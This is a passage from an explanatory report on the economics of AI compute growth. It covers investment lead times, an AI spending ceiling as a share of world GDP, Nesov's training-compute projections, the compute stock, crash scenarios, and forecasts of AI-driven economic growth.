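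How long investors have to wait depends on the lead time between planning a model and deploying it, which grows with the size of the investment. A developer can rent a few hundred chips within days, but getting millions requires new data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories.

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
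| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Substantially upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Investment increases ten-thousandfold from the first row to the last, which is four tenfold increases, and the lead time rises by four to five years. This gives the estimate of about one more year of lead time per tenfold increase in investment.

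Edelman and Ho apply it to OpenAI, which they thought had a little over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect it around 2035, which implies average growth of only about 1.5x a year. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would delay the cluster by less than two years. Their forecast delay is five years because they let the delays accumulate as the cluster grows. The 2035 date therefore depends heavily on whether investors wait for the results of each step.

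Edelman and Ho have doubts about this themselves. Better benchmarks, or better ways of predicting a model's economic value, could let investors judge a step before anyone deploys the model. Money and political will can also shorten construction. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when similar projects usually take one to two years. Developers could apply for permits before they have the funding, and robots might eventually speed up building. Edelman and Ho also say that each tenfold increase might add only four months instead of eight, although elsewhere they use a full year. They still expect a slowdown, but are much less sure how large it will be.

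Spending has so far grown faster than Edelman and Ho expected. OpenAI's compute spending more than doubled in 2025, and the company planned to triple it in 2026. Anthropic has signed contracts that run to 2045 without waiting for results. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring. EconoTimes reports that he therefore plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what he considers possible, so that Anthropic can still pay if demand disappoints. A company can thus make large commitments and still show some of the caution that Edelman and Ho describe.

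Their argument about lead times has held up better than their argument about waiting. Many of Anthropic's leases have not started yet, and late deliveries are holding back Microsoft's spending. The longest delays in the table come from new chip factories, which matter most at investments of around $300 billion, and no single developer is known to have compute on that scale.

### Signs that the limit is binding

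Slower growth in capex could come from a shortage of either money or supplies. Orders, borrowing costs and chip rental prices can help show which. The table uses credit spreads, the extra interest a borrower pays above a safe rate.

| Sign | If supplies run short | If customers or investors hold back | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Late deliveries | Cancelled orders and abandoned leases | Late deliveries at Microsoft |
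| Credit spreads | Little change | Wider spreads, first for weaker borrowers | The cost of insuring hyperscaler debt has risen, especially for lower-rated companies |
| Chip rents | Stable or rising | Falling unusually fast | Up around 30 percent from January to May 2026 |

The evidence on spreads comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The BIS attributes the increase both to the amount of new debt and to doubts about whether the projects will pay off, so spreads would have risen somewhat even if lenders had stayed confident. Its earlier bulletin, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), judged the risks to financial stability moderate. It also found that share prices had far outpaced debt prices, which suggests that shareholders were counting on earnings that lenders did not take for granted.

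Chip rents can fall even when demand is healthy, because older chips have to compete with better ones. If each year's new chips give 1.35 to 1.49 times as much computing per dollar as the previous year's, the rent of an existing chip should fall by a quarter to a third a year. A faster fall would point to too much capacity. It would also shorten the useful life of the equipment and so raise the revenue its owners need while their actual revenue was falling.

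Bazilian (2026), in *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet*, suggests also watching how fully companies use their data centres, how much cash the centres generate, whether markets keep absorbing the debt, and whether new sites get electricity. Share prices react sooner but are noisier. On December 4, after news that OpenAI's revenue was flat, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12 percent. Nvidia fell 8 percent, but its chief executive had also faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before. Capex would probably react last, since companies with long contracts may have to keep paying for new capacity well after demand weakens.

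## Projecting compute growth after the ceiling is reached

If AI companies get the revenue and financing they need, their spending can grow faster than the economy until it reaches the ceiling. How long that takes depends on their spending's current share of the economy, how fast that share rises, and how high the ceiling is.

### When spending reaches the ceiling

Let s₀ be AI investment's present share of world GDP and S the ceiling. If AI investment grows by a factor a each year and GDP by a factor b, the share after t years is s₀(a/b)^t. Setting this equal to S and taking logarithms gives the number of years until spending reaches the ceiling:

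T = ln(S / s₀) / (ln a − ln b).

Inflation cancels out as long as a and b are both in nominal dollars. The central case starts from 0.9 percent in 2026, with AI investment growing 60 percent a year and world GDP growing 5 percent in nominal terms, so the share rises 1.52x a year. For a ceiling of 5 percent,

T = ln(5 / 0.9) / (ln 1.6 − ln 1.05) = 1.71 / 0.42 = 4.1 years.

The 0.9 percent is an average over 2026, so the dates below count from the middle of that year.

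| Ceiling | Years to reach it | Date | AI investment per year by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9 | spring 2029 | $4.4 trillion |
| 5% | 4.1 | summer 2030 | $7.7 trillion |
| 10% | 5.7 | early 2032 | $17 trillion |

Each doubling of the ceiling extends fast growth by 1.6 years. Forecasters who disagree about whether AI could take 5 or 10 percent of world output therefore differ by less than two years on when the slowdown comes.

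They might disagree far more about how fast spending will grow before it reaches the ceiling. The next table pairs the low starting share with the slowest growth and the high starting share with the fastest.

| Ceiling | Slow (0.6%, rising 1.25x a year) | Central (0.9%, rising 1.52x) | Fast (1.0%, rising 1.75x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2033 | 2029 | 2028 |
| 5% | 2036 | 2030 | 2029 |
| 10% | 2039 | 2032 | 2030 |

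Most of the spread in when spending reaches the 5 percent ceiling comes from uncertainty about how fast its share grows. With everything else at its central value, lowering the starting share from 1.0 to 0.6 percent delays that date by 1.2 years, while lowering the share's annual growth from 1.75x to 1.25x delays it by 4.6 years.

The central case projects more AI spending than most analysts do. It puts AI investment at 2.1 percent of world GDP in 2028, 50 percent more than Goldman Sachs forecasts. Recent growth has been even faster than the central case assumes. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI compute rose more than 140 percent in each of 2024 and 2025. If world AI investment grew at that pace from now on, it would reach 5 percent of GDP in about two years. But the growth forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are well below that, so growth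 already seems to be slowing.

### Growth before and after the ceiling

After the ceiling is reached, companies' annual purchases of computing capacity grow 1.44x a year, using the earlier round figures of 3 percent growth for the economy and 1.4x for price-performance. Over a decade, that multiplies annual purchases by 39, while growth of 4.5x a year would multiply them by 3.4 million.

The old trend can't last another ten years because it would become too expensive. Training Grok 4 cost $490 million. After ten more years of the trend, a run would use 3.4 million times as much compute. Computing would be 29 times cheaper by then if it improved by 1.4x a year, but the run would still cost about $58 trillion in today's money, or about a third of world output in the mid-2030s.

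The date at which spending reaches the ceiling makes no difference to how much capacity companies buy in 2036, provided they get there by then. Between 2026 and 2036, yearly purchases of capacity grow by

(S / s₀) × 39,

because the share can contribute only the ratio of the ceiling to its starting value, however quickly it rises. Purchases therefore grow 130-fold with a ceiling of 3 percent, about 220-fold with 5 percent and 430-fold with 10 percent. If the share instead levels off at 1.4 percent, as Goldman's forecast for 2028 would suggest, they grow about 60-fold.

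Training compute can grow faster than purchases until the one-time gains are used up. These gains total 12x in the earlier middle estimate. With a 5 percent ceiling, they would let training compute grow about 2,600-fold by 2036, an average of 2.2x a year. The most generous combination, a 10 percent ceiling and one-time gains of 103x, gives about 44,000-fold growth. Continuing the trend of 4.5x a year would give almost 80 times as much.

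Much of the slowdown would come before spending reaches its ceiling. In the central case, purchases of capacity grow only 2.2x a year before then, because real spending grows 1.57x and price-performance 1.4x. Once the leading labs have used up their one-time gains, training compute can grow no faster than that. On a log scale, the fall from 4.5x to 2.2x is about three fifths of the total fall to 1.44x. A slowdown to 2.2x in 2028 or 2029 therefore wouldn't show that spending had reached the limit set by the economy.

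Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI described this earlier slowdown in a 2025 podcast. Edelman expected growth in training compute to fall from 5x to between 2.5x and 3x a year once developers stopped making their runs longer. Developers could keep up the old pace for another couple of years by training on entire clusters instead of parts of them, but she doubted they would. They still expected the largest run of 2030 to use about 10^29 FLOP. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, that requires growth of 2.6x a year until the end of 2030, which is within Edelman's range.

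### Why the compute stock slows later than purchases

The compute stock responds to a slowdown in purchases only gradually. Let K be the stock, P the capacity bought per year and δ the fraction that wears out or falls out of use each year. The stock changes at the rate

dK/dt = P − δK.

Dividing by K gives its growth rate:

growth of K = P/K − δ.

In this equation, the stock's growth rate depends on how large purchases are relative to the stock, not on how fast purchases are growing. When purchases stop growing quickly, their size doesn't suddenly fall, so the stock's growth rate doesn't either.

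If purchases have grown at a steady continuous rate g for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate. Then P/K = g + δ, and the stock equals 1/(g + δ) times yearly purchases. When the growth of purchases drops from g₁ to g₂, the stock keeps growing faster than purchases until it reaches its new, higher ratio to them. The total gain is

(g₁ + δ) / (g₂ + δ).

Suppose growth in purchases slows from 3.3x a year to 1.44x, and a fifth of the stock wears out each year. The continuous growth rates are ln 3.3 = 1.19 and ln 1.44 = 0.365, and adding the wear-out rate of 0.2 to each gives 1.39 and 0.565. The stock therefore ends up about 1.39 / 0.565 = 2.5 times as large as it would have been if its own growth had dropped to 1.44x immediately.

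The table compares this case with the slower growth of 2.5x a year since 2024.

| Year after purchases slow | Stock growth, if purchases had grown 3.3x | Gain so far | Stock growth, if purchases had grown 2.5x | Gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.4x | 1.6x | 2.0x | 1.4x |
| Second | 1.8x | 2.0x | 1.7x | 1.7x |
| Third | 1.6x | 2.2x | 1.6x | 1.8x |
| Fourth | 1.5x | 2.3x | 1.5x | 1.9x |
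| Eventually | 1.44x | 2.5x | 1.44x | 2.0x |

These gains are slightly larger than the earlier estimate of the gain from previous years' chips, which used yearly totals and so ignored growth within each year. In the central case, where purchases grow 2.2x a year before reaching the ceiling, the gain is only about 1.75x. The gain is smaller when spending approaches the ceiling more gradually.

It also fades quickly, with half of the gain arriving within about fifteen months and most of it within three years. The total stock still nearly doubles in the year after purchases hit the ceiling, so someone watching only the stock might easily miss the change.

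### Nesov's projection

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, reached a similar result without using GDP at all. He started from the largest training systems, meaning the groups of chips that can work on one model:

| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips (GPT-4) | 7 × 10^18 | not given |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100 chips | 10^20 | $4 billion to $5 billion |
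| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22 billion to $28 billion |
| 2028, on trend | not specified | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |
| 2030, on trend | not specified | not given | $770 billion |

Between 2022 and 2026, the computing power of AI training systems grew about 160-fold, or 3.55x a year, while their cost rose 2.35x a year. Nesov thought a $140 billion system in 2028 was borderline plausible, but that a $770 billion system in 2030 probably couldn't happen unless AI had become far more capable by then.

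If the 2028 system is built, training systems will have become about 2,000 times as powerful in six years. If budgets then stop growing, only price-performance will improve, by about 1.4x a year. Another 2,000-fold increase would take more than 22 years (ln 2,000 / ln 1.4), until around 2050. Nesov added that developers would also run short of natural text to train on at about the same time, so the second increase would probably improve AI less than the first.

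His limit is what a single company can pay, which is much lower than any of the ceilings on world spending. The world economy could afford either a $140 billion system in 2028, at about 0.1 percent of world GDP, or the $770 billion system in 2030, at about 0.5 percent. If budgets grew with the economy at 3 percent a year after 2028 instead of staying flat, compute would grow 1.44x a year and the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 21 years. This is nearly the same as the result with flat budgets, because in both projections almost all the growth in compute after spending levels off comes from better price-performance.

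### Three replies

One commenter on the post preferred to count chips instead of dollars. Training compute is then the product of computing power per square millimetre of chip, the area of chips the world produces, the fraction used for one run, and the length of the run. For the next three years, the commenter estimated annual growth of 1.35x from better chips, 1.65x from production and 1.5x from the fraction used, or about 3.4x in total, which closely matches Nesov's trend. After the slowdown, the commenter expected production to grow 1.3x a year and chips to improve 1.2x, giving about 1.55x a year instead of 1.4x.

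Part of the difference comes from an implicit assumption that spending grows. Buying 30 percent more chip area each year requires more money unless the cost per unit of area falls, and Nesov replied that it probably won't, because chips are becoming more complicated to make. The two methods agree if budgets grow about 10 percent a year, because 1.1 × 1.4 is also about 1.55. Nesov found that growth rate plausible after comparing the largest projects of the dot-com boom with hyperscaler budgets 25 years later, which were three to four times as large after inflation. He moved his estimated date for the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to 2045.

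One company's budget can grow 10 percent a year because it starts as a tiny share of the economy. That rate is harder to sustain for the whole industry once it reaches its ceiling. If the industry's spending grew 10 percent a year while the economy grew 3 percent, its share of the economy would double in about ten years.

Another objection was that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink as spending levelled off, making computing cheaper. Nesov calculated the most this could save. He assumed that a system of 100,000 H100 chips cost $49,000 per chip, including about $34,000 for servers. If as much as 90 percent of the server price were profit, removing all of it would cut the total cost by 62 percent. At a growth rate of 1.4x a year, that would shorten the 22.5 years by 2.8. The 1.4-fold gain estimated earlier for whole data centres would shorten them by one year.

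The most serious objection was to the 1.4x itself. A commenter argued that chips keep improving only because companies spend more and more on chip research, and that this money increasingly comes from sales of AI chips. If sales leveled off, research budgets would too, and price-performance might almost stop improving. This argument has some support from research cited by Cunningham and colleagues, which found that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors requires ever more research effort.

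Nesov treated 1.4x as a historical anchor and did not claim to know what would sustain it. He pointed out that chip improvements take many years to develop, so most of the benefit from the money AI brought in during the 2020s is yet to come. Sales of phones and other products also fund chip research. At the ceiling, research budgets would no longer grow quickly, but they would be several times larger than they are now. That might keep progress close to its old pace for some years, but it is less likely to do so for twenty.

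How fast compute grows after the ceiling depends heavily on who is right about this:

| Price-performance per year | Compute growth at the ceiling | Growth in ten years | Years for a 2,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49x (Epoch AI's recent estimate for chips) | 1.53x | 72-fold | 18 |
| 1.4x (central case) | 1.44x | 39-fold | 21 |
| 1.25x (if buildings and power get no cheaper) | 1.29x | 13-fold | 30 |
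| 1.18x (half the central rate, in logarithms) | 1.22x | 7-fold | 38 |
| No improvement | 1.03x | 1.3-fold | 257 |

Korinek and McKelvey's figures point to the lower half of the table. They found that American AI computing capacity grew more than 200 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. If capacity tripled while spending grew 2.4x, each dollar bought about 1.25 times as much capacity as the year before. But both growth rates are rounded lower bounds, and shortages may have kept prices high.

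If computing gets cheaper at half the rate, compute grows 7-fold instead of 39-fold over ten years at the ceiling. Doubling the ceiling from 5 to 10 percent only doubles the final level of compute. For forecasts beyond the early 2030s, research on what drives chip progress would therefore be more useful than a better estimate of the ceiling.

### A more gradual slowdown

In 2026 Nesov published new estimates of how much compute a leading company could use to train its largest model each year. They rise from 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10^28 in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031, which is growth of 3.9x a year until 2028 and then 2.2x a year until 2031. He had previously expected growth to drop straight to 1.4x a year once budgets stopped rising.

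The new estimates assume a leading company's total capacity grows from 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027 to 17 in 2028, 28 in 2029 and 40 in 2030. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the 12 gigawatts added in 2030 would cost about $490 billion, roughly half of what the world is investing in AI in 2026. The 2031 model would train on 11 gigawatts of hardware worth about $450 billion, more than three times as much as the system Nesov had called borderline plausible for 2028. He now expects companies to find much more money than he expected in 2025, but to spend it over more years.

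The two sets of FLOP figures aren't directly comparable. The newer ones assume that developers train with shorter, less precise numbers, which lets the same chips perform at least twice as many operations.

### Halperin's version of the argument

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, wrote *Running out of GDP: Straight lines to long timelines*, which was still forthcoming in September 2026. That month, Cunningham and colleagues, including Halperin, cited it among the best evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration of AI. According to their one-sentence summary, productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research and development. The constraint is therefore the whole economy, as in the GDP projection, rather than one company's budget, as in Nesov's.

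In earlier forum comments, Halperin asked for the source of an estimate that scaling would become about three times slower once funding stopped growing at its current rate. He also roughly estimated that AI able to do month-long tasks would need 3.5 orders of magnitude more effective training compute than OpenAI's o3 model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra compute. His straight-line forecast was that if effective compute kept growing 10x a year, such AI would arrive in early 2029, though he noted that this ran into the compute slowdown of the late 2020s.

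A straight-line forecast is more sensitive to error when the date it predicts is close to the ceiling. If it underestimates the compute needed by a factor of ten, making up the difference takes more than six years after the slowdown, compared with eighteen months before it. Better algorithms would shorten both delays, but a small error could still add years.

### A gradual levelling-off or a crash

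The formula for T assumes that spending grows at full speed until it hits the ceiling and then stops outgrowing the economy overnight. A more natural assumption is that growth slows as investors run out of profitable projects. A simple way to model this is to make the share's growth rate proportional to the room left below the ceiling:

growth of s = k(1 − s/S).

With a ceiling of 5 percent, k has to be 0.51 for the share to start out growing 1.52x a year. The table compares this gradual path with the sudden stop.

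| Middle of | Share, sudden stop | Growth of purchases | Share, gradual | Growth of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.9% | 2.2x | 0.9% | 2.2x |
| 2028 | 2.1% | 2.2x | 1.9% | 2.0x |
| 2030 | 4.9% | 2.2x | 3.2% | 1.7x |
| 2032 | 5% | 1.44x | 4.1% | 1.6x |
| 2034 | 5% | 1.44x | 4.7% | 1.5x |
| 2036 | 5% | 1.44x | 4.9% | 1.5x |

On the gradual path, growth slows without an abrupt drop in any year. Companies buy about a third less capacity in 2030 than they would with a sudden stop, but almost the same amount in 2036. An observer in 2028 could hardly tell the two paths apart, because spending forecasts are often wrong by more than the difference between them.

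Spending could also rise too far and then collapse, as American housing investment did. The stock equation shows how this might happen even if demand for AI keeps growing. To make the stock grow at rate g, companies have to buy (g + δ)K of capacity each year. If customers' demand for compute grows 2.2x a year, companies that match their capacity to demand need to buy 0.99K. If demand growth slows to 1.44x, they need only 0.57K, which is 43 percent less. Economists call this the accelerator effect. Chip makers would face a severe slump while use of AI was still growing 44 percent a year.

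The one-time gain in the compute stock will therefore occur only if companies keep buying at the ceiling after demand growth has slowed, and find uses for the extra chips. Falling rents would help, since cheaper computing encourages developers to run more experiments and larger training runs. But demand may not respond strongly enough, and a crash seems at least as plausible as a smooth transition.

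Some critics expect a crash because they think the investment was a mistake from the start. In a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Storm argues that AI tools trained for particular fields, such as law or finance, will probably pay off, but that the enormous spending on general-purpose language models will not. Bengio and colleagues more cautiously call the returns uncertain, noting that consumers still have little trust in AI, that many companies struggle to adopt it, and that the computing for each next-generation model may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Storm's argument is hard to reconcile with the growth in AI revenue since he made it, although that growth alone doesn't show that the data centres will earn back their cost.

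A crash would do less damage to the compute stock than to the companies that own it. If purchases had been growing 2.2x a year, then suddenly fell by half, about as far as housing investment fell, and grew 1.44x a year afterwards, the stock would still grow 2.7-fold in the next three years. It would have grown 4.8-fold if spending had stayed at the ceiling, so the crash would set it back by about a year and a half. Purchases would have to fall by 80 percent for the stock to shrink. Projects under construction would also limit the fall, since some take four or five years and owners would probably finish those that were nearly complete.

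A slump could reduce frontier training more than it reduced the total stock of compute. OpenAI relies on investors to cover its losses, and a lab short of cash would probably cut research before service to paying customers. Stronger companies such as Google could then buy chips and half-finished sites cheaply, so the largest training runs might recover sooner than the industry did. Chip production would take longer to recover if manufacturers cancelled new factories during the slump, since the shortage would appear years later, as demand was coming back. Nesov similarly thought that average budget growth of 10 percent a year would probably combine a painful collapse in the early 2030s with faster growth afterwards from a lower base.

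## How much faster the economy would have to grow

Growth of 1.44x a year at the ceiling assumes that the world economy keeps growing at about 3 percent. AI may raise that rate, and some forecasters expect it to rise tenfold. Once AI takes a fixed share of GDP and price-performance improves 1.4x a year, converting economic growth into compute growth takes one multiplication:

growth factor of compute = (1 + GDP growth) × 1.4.

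| World GDP growth per year | Compute growth per year | Years for a tenfold increase | Increase in 10 years | Increase in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.44x | 6.3 | 39-fold | 1,500-fold |
| 7% | 1.50x | 5.7 | 57-fold | 3,200-fold |
| 30% | 1.82x | 3.8 | 400-fold | 160,000-fold |
| 221% | 4.5x | 1.5 | 3.4 million-fold | 12 trillion-fold |

For compute to keep growing 4.5x a year, the economy would have to grow by a factor of 4.5 / 1.4, or about 3.2, every year. After ten years it would be about 118,000 times its present size.

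The rising spending share and the other bounded terms have multiplied training compute by about 3.1x a year. When they reach their limits, even explosive economic growth, meaning 30 percent a year or more, would replace only part of that. Growth of 30 percent instead of 3 percent would add a factor of only 1.26 a year, which is about a fifth of the lost pace, measured in logarithms.

A simple calculation shows how extreme a yearly tripling would be. If each dollar of capital keeps producing the same output, the economy grows as fast as its capital stock:

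growth = i × (Y/K) − δ,

where i is the fraction of output invested, Y/K the yearly output per dollar of capital, and δ the fraction of capital that wears out each year. The world invests about 27 percent of its output. The figures that Wachter and Wachter use imply that American capital was worth about $66 trillion in 2022, when GDP was $25.5 trillion, so a dollar of capital supported 39 cents of output. With their 7 percent depreciation for ordinary capital, growth of 3 percent requires 37 cents, which is close to the actual figure. Growth of 30 percent requires $1.37, and growth of 221 percent about $8.50. Even if people consumed nothing and invested everything, a yearly tripling would need each dollar of capital to produce $2.28 a year, about six times as much as now.

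Faster economic growth also delays when AI spending reaches the ceiling, because the ceiling rises with the economy. If AI investment keeps rising 60 percent a year and inflation stays the same, world growth of 7 percent a year would delay reaching a 5 percent ceiling by about five months. Growth of 30 percent a year starting today would delay it by five years. Until then, purchases of computing capacity would still grow only 2.2x a year, because spending would grow no faster than before.

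Over decades, though, the differences compound. If the economy grows 7 percent a year instead of 3, compute is 1.5 times as large after ten years and twice as large after twenty. If it grows 30 percent a year, compute is ten times as large after ten years and a hundred times as large after twenty. Nesov's second 2,000-fold increase, which takes 21 years at the ceiling with ordinary growth, would take 19 years with 7 percent growth and 13 with 30 percent.

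### Forecasts of AI's effect on growth

Some forecasts cover the whole economy's growth and others only AI's contribution to it. For the second kind, the table adds baseline growth of 3 percent. It also applies forecasts for the American economy to the world.

| Forecast | Method | GDP growth per year | Compute growth at a fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, 2024 | Counts the tasks AI can do and the costs it saves; 0.7 percentage points of productivity over ten years | 3.1% | 1.44x |
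| IMF, October 2026 | Official forecast for 2026 | 3.1% | 1.44x |
| Tyler Cowen, 2025 | Informal guess of half a point a year, because people and institutions adapt slowly | 3.5% | 1.45x |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Estimates how much work AI could automate; 7% more world output over ten years | 3.7% | 1.45x |
| Wachter and Wachter, three scenarios for 2024 to 2030 | Infer productivity from AI companies' investment | 3.8%, 5.7% or 10% | 1.45x, 1.48x or 1.54x |
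| Wachter and Wachter, very long run | Infer growth from share prices | about 7% | 1.50x |
| Elon Musk, 2026 | Prediction that the economy doubles in five or six years | 12% to 15% | 1.57x to 1.61x |
| Explosive growth | Models in which AI replaces human labour | 30% | 1.82x |

Acemoglu and Cowen's disagreement with Wachter and Wachter matters a great deal for wages, tax revenue and interest rates, but much less for compute. Compute growth varies only from 1.44x to 1.50x across economic growth forecasts of 3 to 7 percent, compared with 1.29x to 1.53x across the plausible range for price-performance growth, 1.25x to 1.49x.

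Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That would make the world economy about 41 percent larger. If the share of output spent on compute stayed fixed, compute would also rise by about 41 percent. That is less than one year's growth at the ceiling and less than three months' growth at 4.5x a year.

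### What share prices imply about growth

Wachter and Wachter's estimate of 7 percent starts from a standard formula for the price of a share. If a company will pay a dividend D next year, its dividends grow at a rate g for ever, and investors require a return r, the share is worth

P = D / (r − g), so g = r − D/P.

Wachter and Wachter calculate the required return by adding a 5 percent premium for risk to the 2.7 percent that investors could earn above inflation on safe 30-year government bonds. They round the sum to 8 percent. In May 2026 the dividends of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were 1.06 percent of share prices. Subtracting this from the required return leaves growth of about 7 percent a year after inflation.

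This result depends heavily on the assumed risk premium. If investors accept a premium of 4 percent instead of 5, implied growth falls by one percentage point. The formula also leaves out share buybacks, through which companies return money to shareholders without paying dividends. If buybacks were as large as dividends, total payouts would be 2.1 percent of share prices and implied growth would be about 6 percent.

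Profits can also outgrow the economy for years if workers receive a smaller share of output. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, puts the labour share of business output at 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. But profits, like AI investment, cannot take a growing share of output forever. Investors may also be too optimistic.

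Wachter and Wachter use the 7 percent to estimate how often AI will make another large advance. From AI companies' investment, they had already inferred that one such advance multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. If p is the yearly probability of another, expected growth is

p × (2.7 − 1) = 7 percent,

which gives a probability of about 4 percent a year. Growth in this model comes in rare jumps. There is a 44 percent chance of no jump at all in twenty years, so the most likely outcome is well below the average.

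The whole economy also takes a long time to approach 7 percent growth, because the jumps affect only the AI sector. In the mildest scenario, AI raises output by 5 percent by 2030 and by an expected 30 percent by 2050, which adds about 1 percent a year to growth between those dates. In the most extreme scenario, AI raises output by 58 percent by 2030 and 231 percent by 2050, which adds about 3.8 percent a year. Total growth reaches 7 percent a year only when AI makes up nearly the whole economy. A forecaster who uses 7 percent growth in the projection for the 2030s is therefore assuming something close to the most extreme scenario.

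The size of the AI sector affects compute more than the economy's growth rate does. Wachter and Wachter expect AI to produce between 8 and 39 percent of output after 2030, enough to sustain investment of 1.7 to 8.4 percent of GDP. The top of that range would allow five times as much investment, and so five times as much compute, as the bottom. Economic growth of 7 percent a year instead of 3 would take about forty years to make the same difference. These are shares of the American economy, so the limit on investment worldwide would rise as much only if AI became equally important elsewhere.

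### Could the economy grow 30 percent a year?

If the world economy grew 30 percent a year, it would double roughly every two years and eight months. The best-known arguments that AI could cause such growth come from a 2021 report by Tom Davidson and a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains these arguments and disputes them.

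Both works start from a standard description of how an economy produces its output:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α).

Here K is capital, L is labour, and A measures technology. The exponent α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, or the percentage by which output rises when capital rises 1 percent. Since the number of workers grows slowly, each additional machine normally adds less output than the one before, and growth eventually depends on better technology. But if AI can do everything workers do, companies can buy labour as they buy machines. Doubling both inputs then doubles output, and the larger output pays for more of both.

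Research makes the effect stronger, since a larger economy can also run more AI researchers. FAI reports that Erdil and Besiroglu use an elasticity of 0.32 for the effect of research effort on technology. Doubling everything then doubles output even if the inputs that money can multiply have an elasticity of only 0.68 in production. Output rises 2^0.68, or 1.60x, directly and 2^0.32, or 1.25x, through better technology, which multiply to 2x. Growth speeds up as the economy gets larger if the two elasticities add up to more than 1, and slows down if they add up to less.

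FAI objects to how much depends on which side of this threshold the economy falls. Economists have measured these elasticities only in economies that resemble today's, and FAI expects the 0.32 to shrink towards zero as the number of researchers grows, unless there is a major breakthrough. It cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that their estimate already includes this decline. To offset it, research effort has to grow by only about 5.5 percent a year, far more slowly than the supply of computing power grows even at the ceiling. This is a good answer for a decade or two, but it assumes that research productivity won't fall much faster when research speeds up.

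Another objection, which FAI takes from the economist Charles Jones, is that growth depends on whatever remains hard to improve, a form of Baumol's cost disease. Suppose AI took over four fifths of all work, and everyone who had done it moved to the remaining fifth. If the economy needed both kinds of work in fixed proportions, output could rise fivefold and then no further until the remaining fifth became more productive. At 30 percent growth a year, the economy would reach that limit in about six years.

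Supporters of explosive growth can answer that AI and robots would eventually do the remaining fifth too. FAI doubts that this would be enough, because customers often want a person even when a machine can do the job. Machines already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington earned $17.47 an hour plus tips, several times the average wage in India. How much the demand for human service would hold back the whole economy depends on the share of income people would spend on it. The effect would be small if they bought a fixed number of hours of service and much more of everything else.

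FAI also argues that spending would fall short of production if the owners of AI put all their income into more capital. This argument seems weaker, because buying chips, factories and power plants is also spending. A build-out could continue as long as investors expected people to want what it would eventually produce, though it could end in a crash if those investors were wrong.

Sustained growth of 30 percent has little historical precedent. Among the fastest episodes that Wachter and Wachter list, Japan's output per person rose tenfold between 1945 and 1970, or 9.6 percent a year, and South Korea's rose thirteenfold in thirty years, or 8.9 percent a year. Both countries were catching up with technology that already existed. Britain's output per person rose only 1.7-fold in the eighty years of its first industrial revolution. FAI also cites Thomas Philippon's finding that productivity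 grows by fairly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, and that the pace in the United States has changed only once in the past 130 years, around 1930. FAI expects AI to cause another such change, with a speed-up that could be "quite dramatic" but temporary.

None of this rules out a few years of extremely fast growth. An economy with AI workers would differ from every economy in the record, so historical growth rates are weak evidence about it. But a few years of fast growth would add less compute than one might expect. Six years of 30 percent annual economic growth would leave compute about four times as large as six years at 3 percent would, and on its present trend compute grows that much in less than a year.

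### American growth up to late 2026

*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (US Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) reports that American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent after inflation, revised up from an initial estimate of 3.4 percent. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the revision to the AI build-out, software investment and consumer spending.

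But an annual rate is how much the economy would grow if one quarter's growth continued for a year. The rates for the previous three quarters were 0.2, 2.1 and 2.2 percent, so the economy grew about 2.2 percent in the year to the third quarter, which is ordinary for the United States.

AI investment has been rising much faster. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that spending on computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter, according to the first official estimate. Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3 percent, and Rainey writes that data centres were squeezing out home building. Such displacement is one reason a large increase in AI investment need not raise total growth by much.

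Imports are a more important reason. GDP adds up what an economy spends and then subtracts imports, because another country produced them:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

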